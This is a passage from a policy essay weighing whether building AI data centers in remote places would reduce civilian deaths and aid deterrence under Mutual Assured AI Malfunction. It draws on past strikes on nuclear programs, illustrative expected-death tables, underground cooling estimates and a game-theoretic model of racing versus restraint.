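Al Kibar is a weak precedent for AI in this respect. Assad wanted to hide his reactor and claimed that the bombs had hit an empty building. No president could say that about a company's large campus, because customers would ask about the outage, investors would ask about the money, and commercial satellites would photograph the ruins. A secret military site for training AI would be closer to Al Kibar, since its owner might prefer not to admit that it existed.

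Distance can also weaken the threat. MIRI's checklist for successful deterrence requires that the threatened loss outweigh what the rival would gain by going ahead. A government is more willing to attack a remote data center, but the rival would lose mostly machines and time. A rival that expects superintelligence to make it dominant might accept that risk.

### The case for building them there anyway

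Delaney doubts that mutual sabotage will restrain AI development. But for anyone who prefers mutual sabotage to an American race for superintelligence, Delaney recommends building data centers at remote sites, because an attack there would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. Delaney adds that the sites should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure, which is a stricter condition than being far from a city.

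If attacks are going to happen anyway, there is a strong case for putting data centers far from cities. The more ambitious argument is that remote siting makes the threat of attack believable, which will discourage governments from racing, so nobody will have to attack. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government starts a dangerous AI project and a 2% chance that a rival bombs the project if it does, for an overall attack risk of 1%. If remote siting raises the chance that a project is bombed to 5%, but fear of an attack cuts the chance of starting one to 20%, the overall risk is still 1%.

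The number of deaths to expect also depends on whether an attack would lead to a wider war:

Expected deaths = chance of attack × (deaths near the site + chance of war × deaths in the war)

The numbers below are invented for illustration and assume that a war would kill ten million people.

| Site | Chance of attack | Deaths near the site | Chance of war after an attack | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
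| Near a city | 1% | 1,000 | 10% | 10,010 |
| Remote | 1% | 50 | 10% | About 10,000 |
| Remote, attack twice as likely | 2% | 50 | 10% | About 20,000 |
| Remote, attack twice as likely, war half as likely | 2% | 50 | 5% | About 10,000 |

Saving 950 people near the site makes almost no difference to the total when an attack could start a wider war. Remote siting helps if it discourages governments from racing or makes retaliation milder, and it backfires if it only makes attacks more likely. Without any danger of a wider war, the site near a city would have 10 expected deaths and the remote site only 1, even if an attack on the remote site were twice as likely. The case for remote siting is therefore strongest when the owner can't retaliate on a large scale, as Iraq could not in 1981.

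### Where the largest campuses are

Companies are already building some of the largest AI campuses in thinly populated places, mainly for cheap land and power. In December 2024, Meta announced a campus on farmland in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which has about 20,000 residents, and said it expected to employ about 500 people there permanently. OpenAI's first Stargate campus is on the outskirts of Abilene, Texas, a city of about 130,000. But xAI installed its Colossus supercomputer in a former appliance factory in Memphis, which has about 600,000 people. Since 2022, China has been steering data centers toward inland regions such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia.

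Many people could be at a remote data center during an attack, even if its permanent staff is small. Meta expected about 5,000 construction workers in Louisiana at the peak, ten times the permanent staff. Israel bombed the reactors in Iraq and Syria before they were finished, and a government trying to stop an AI project might also want to attack early. A strike on the construction site during a working day could kill far more people than a strike on the completed campus. Developers also tend to open these campuses in stages, with builders working beside halls that are already running.

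Much of the world's other computing is still near large populations. Three counties in Northern Virginia have more than 300 data centers, which carry an estimated 70% of global internet traffic, according to Defense.info. About two million people live in those counties, and the Pentagon and CIA headquarters are a short drive away.

Most of these data centers do ordinary commercial work, but a government that lost its largest AI campuses might take over some of the data centers' chips for research. A rival that wanted to delay AI development by years would then have a reason to attack them too. Remote siting could therefore spare civilians in an attack on one campus, but not in the longer campaign needed for such a delay.

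Building a data center abroad also separates it from its owner's population. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that choosing where to build is now a strategic decision as well as a commercial one. If Iran destroyed an American company's campus in Abu Dhabi, a U.S. president would be freer to hold back from retaliating than if it destroyed one in Texas. But people living near the Abu Dhabi campus would be no safer than those living near the Texas one, and most of them would have had no vote on the American policies that made it a target.

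### Rivals with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when attackers bombed their nuclear sites, whereas the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI compute, both have them.

Jacob Stokes of CNAS made the most prominent recent proposal to consider bombing Chinese data centers, but it is more cautious than some of the coverage suggests. The report's executive summary does not mention bombing and says that AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. Wilkins quotes a blunter line from Stokes, "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions," and his judgment that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes also acknowledges that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed.

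The discussion quickly turns to nuclear weapons. According to 蕃新聞, former *Global Times* editor Hu Xijin replied that China should keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal, which he called its final card in a military confrontation with the United States. He said he wanted to prevent a war by convincing Americans that they would suffer too much if they attacked. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, but an American planner could not safely assume that China's leaders would be much calmer than he is about an attack on a data center in the desert.

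Remote siting could even make a nuclear misunderstanding more likely. China would have few ways to bomb a site deep in the American interior besides the DF-41 and DF-5B, two of its long-range missiles. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether an incoming missile of either type carried a nuclear warhead. This might make China especially reluctant to use them against data centers.

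Some of the empty land that attracts data center developers is also close to nuclear missiles. In July 2025 Tallgrass and Crusoe announced an AI campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming, that could eventually use 10 gigawatts. Cheyenne also has F.E. Warren Air Force Base, which operates about 150 nuclear missiles in silos across Wyoming, Colorado and Nebraska. American officers who saw a Chinese missile heading for the campus would have only minutes to decide whether it was the start of an attack on the silos. An attack on a campus in a suburb far from any missile base might be less likely to lead to nuclear war, but it would kill more people nearby.

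Wildeford and Delaney see fear of escalation as the biggest weakness in the threat to sabotage AI projects. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. That policy covered attacks on civilian infrastructure as well as civilians, so a data center far from homes could still fall under it. They think China's leaders might rather risk American domination than a nuclear war.

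Nuclear-armed states sometimes bomb each other without starting a nuclear war. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days, including at air bases, then agreed to stop. India called its opening strikes measured and said it had avoided Pakistani military facilities. This suggests that careful target selection can help limit a conflict. But it proves little about AI, because India was not trying to stop Pakistan from gaining a technology that might make it dominant, and Pakistan could accept a ceasefire without giving up anything so important.

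### More sites, distant users and no start-up date

Israel could hope to end Syria's nuclear program by destroying one building. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, contrasts nuclear weapons, which require enrichment facilities and leave radiological traces, with AGI, which needs computing power, electricity and expertise. Dozens of facilities around the world already have these. A rival that destroyed one remote campus might gain very little time, so even a politically easy attack may not be worth the risk.

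Building a data center in a remote place also doesn't protect people who depend on its services. Separating AI training from other computing would help them more. Wildeford and Delaney mention more specialized AI infrastructure as one way to support a system of mutual sabotage. If a campus only trained models, a rival could destroy it without cutting off anyone's access to their bank account. But companies make money by using the same chips to serve customers, and a rival would need some way to check that a campus was used only for training.

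An attacker would also have more time to decide, because a data center, unlike a reactor, does not become much more dangerous to people nearby once it starts running. A government could therefore wait for better intelligence or try diplomacy without worrying that a later strike would contaminate a city.

Other pressures to act early would remain. Destroying chips delays AI development less as superintelligence approaches, and a rival's AI might eventually become strong enough to prevent an attack. But no one can predict when either will happen. The CNAS report warns that AGI may not arrive at a distinct, observable moment. Israel had reported start-up dates for Osirak, although they were probably too early. A government watching a rival's AI project would have even less information about timing. That should encourage it to wait, but it also means that someone could always tell a frightened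 leader that time was running out.

### Desert compounds and buried data centers

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends remote data centers, but it also criticizes the idea of a secret American superintelligence project in a desert compound, because rivals could easily see the compound and attack it preemptively. The positions are compatible if the goal is to keep every country's AI projects vulnerable. A government trying to win the race, however, has reason to avoid that vulnerability by defending its data centers, scattering them or putting them underground. Governments that have already decided not to race are therefore the most likely to follow the advice to build remotely deliberately.

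Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data center campus underground would take six to ten years instead of the usual two, at a total cost of several hundred billion dollars. A country that expected superintelligence before the campus was finished would lose more time by building underground than it would from most single attacks.

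Fordow was much easier to bury than a large AI campus because an enrichment plant needs little space or power. The 3,000 centrifuges that Iran planned to install there would have needed at most a few megawatts. A gigawatt campus needs hundreds of times as much, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Removing the heat by evaporating water would require:

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 2,260,000 joules per kilogram ≈ 440 kilograms of water per second

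That is about 38 million liters, or 10 million gallons, a day. By comparison, the Modern War Institute says some of the larger data centers use up to 5 million gallons a day. Operators can save water by cooling with fans and radiators, but these need a lot of outside air. A buried data center would therefore still need a good deal of equipment on the surface, where burial would not protect it.

Burial delayed the attack on Fordow by nine days, but it may also have made Iran's nuclear scientists, who lived among civilians, more attractive targets. Delaney lists assassinating leading AI researchers as one way China might try to slow American AI. Most of these researchers live in or near large cities. If burying a remote data center led a rival to target researchers instead, it could endanger more civilians than leaving the data center exposed would. This may be the best humanitarian argument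 for leaving remote data centers unfortified, although a rival determined enough to kill researchers might do so anyway.

### Missile fields as a model

The United States keeps about 400 nuclear missiles in silos spread across the northern plains. One argument for these missiles is that they act as a "sponge" for enemy warheads. To disarm the United States, an enemy would have to use hundreds of warheads on thinly populated areas, leaving fewer for other targets. James Mattis told senators in 2017, before becoming defense secretary, that an enemy would have to commit two, three or four weapons to be sure of destroying each missile.

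A data center would use up few of an attacker's weapons, unlike a missile silo. Each silo is built to withstand anything short of a very close nuclear explosion, and each missile now carries one warhead, so an attacker uses up more warheads than it destroys. A frontier data center campus can cost tens of billions of dollars, and Iranian drones did lasting damage to Amazon's sites in the Gulf. An attacker could therefore destroy a great deal of valuable equipment with a few conventional weapons and have plenty left for other targets.

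In one respect, distance would protect civilians better around data centers than around missile silos. Conventional bombs on a data center would not produce the fallout that ground-level nuclear explosions at silos would send over towns and cities hundreds of kilometers downwind. The owner of a data center also has less reason to act hastily in a crisis. A government may feel pressure to launch its missiles before an enemy destroys them, but it cannot use a half-trained AI model that way, though it could copy the model elsewhere.

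### Can a threat to sabotage AI work?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks several features that made nuclear deterrence work. During the Cold War, each side could recognize a nuclear attack, identify the attacker and be confident of hitting back. With AI, it is unclear what should trigger a response, and sabotage might fail because the developer could rebuild or move the work. A country could also add computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

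A co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* replied in the comments on the article, proposing that governments treat fully automated AI research, done by thousands of AI systems, as one line that nobody may cross. This process would probably take months and give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. But a company might move from partial to full automation gradually, without any single change that an outside government could recognize.

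Delaney accepts that a vague line can still deter. NATO has not said exactly what would lead its members to shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would. MIRI gives the example of Taiwan, where the United States deliberately leaves its response uncertain. But everyone would recognize a large Chinese attack on Taiwan, whereas it would be much harder to tell when a training run had become dangerous enough to bomb.

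The country under threat could also try to deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation, strengthens its data centers and hides its progress. They call this risky but think it is not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. To prevent this, defenders of MAIM want governments to agree to stay vulnerable. Another reply to the article suggests that countries could keep their compute concentrated even if new methods let them spread it out, and disclose how much they have, where it is and what they use it for.

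An agreement like that would do much more to prevent a war than remote siting would. But countries willing to disclose all this could probably also agree to limit AI development and check that everyone complied. Sabotage would then be a punishment for cheating, which is closer to Yudkowsky's original proposal than to a standoff between rivals who tell each other very little.

Delaney also suggests that supporters of MAIM should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see what a project was doing and disrupt it without bombs. This might save more lives than moving data centers, but weaker security would make it easier to steal a dangerous model. The thief might not be a government trying to slow AI down.

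Other scholars question how dangerous an AI race would be. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, presents the idea that AI will allow a disarming preventive strike as an example of the hype about military AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes an essay by Sarah Kreps, who also co-wrote the studies of attacks on nuclear programs. She argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between rivals more stable. If she is right, threatening data centers to slow AI could remove a source of stability.

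The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the danger more seriously in *Against racing to AGI*. The paper lists preventive war among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which it defines as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. The risk is greatest if a country cannot convince its rivals that it won't use AGI to dominate them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think carefully designed deterrence measures might help cooperation replace a race.

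Their description of the case for racing helps show how strong such a threat would have to be. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

Suppose that the threat of sabotage takes points away from any country that races. If the penalty is more than 1 point, a country does better by holding back when its rival does too, since racing alone would bring fewer than 3 points. If the penalty is between 1 and 2 points, a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, so the two could settle into either restraint or a race, depending on what each expects of the other. If the penalty is more than 2 points, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does.

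Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that their numbers only rank the outcomes, so these thresholds are illustrative. The penalty depends on the chance of an attack and the damage it would do. Remote siting may raise that chance, but it does not increase the damage to the government that owns the data center. For a country with dozens of sites and the money to replace its chips, the penalty could still be too small to stop a race.
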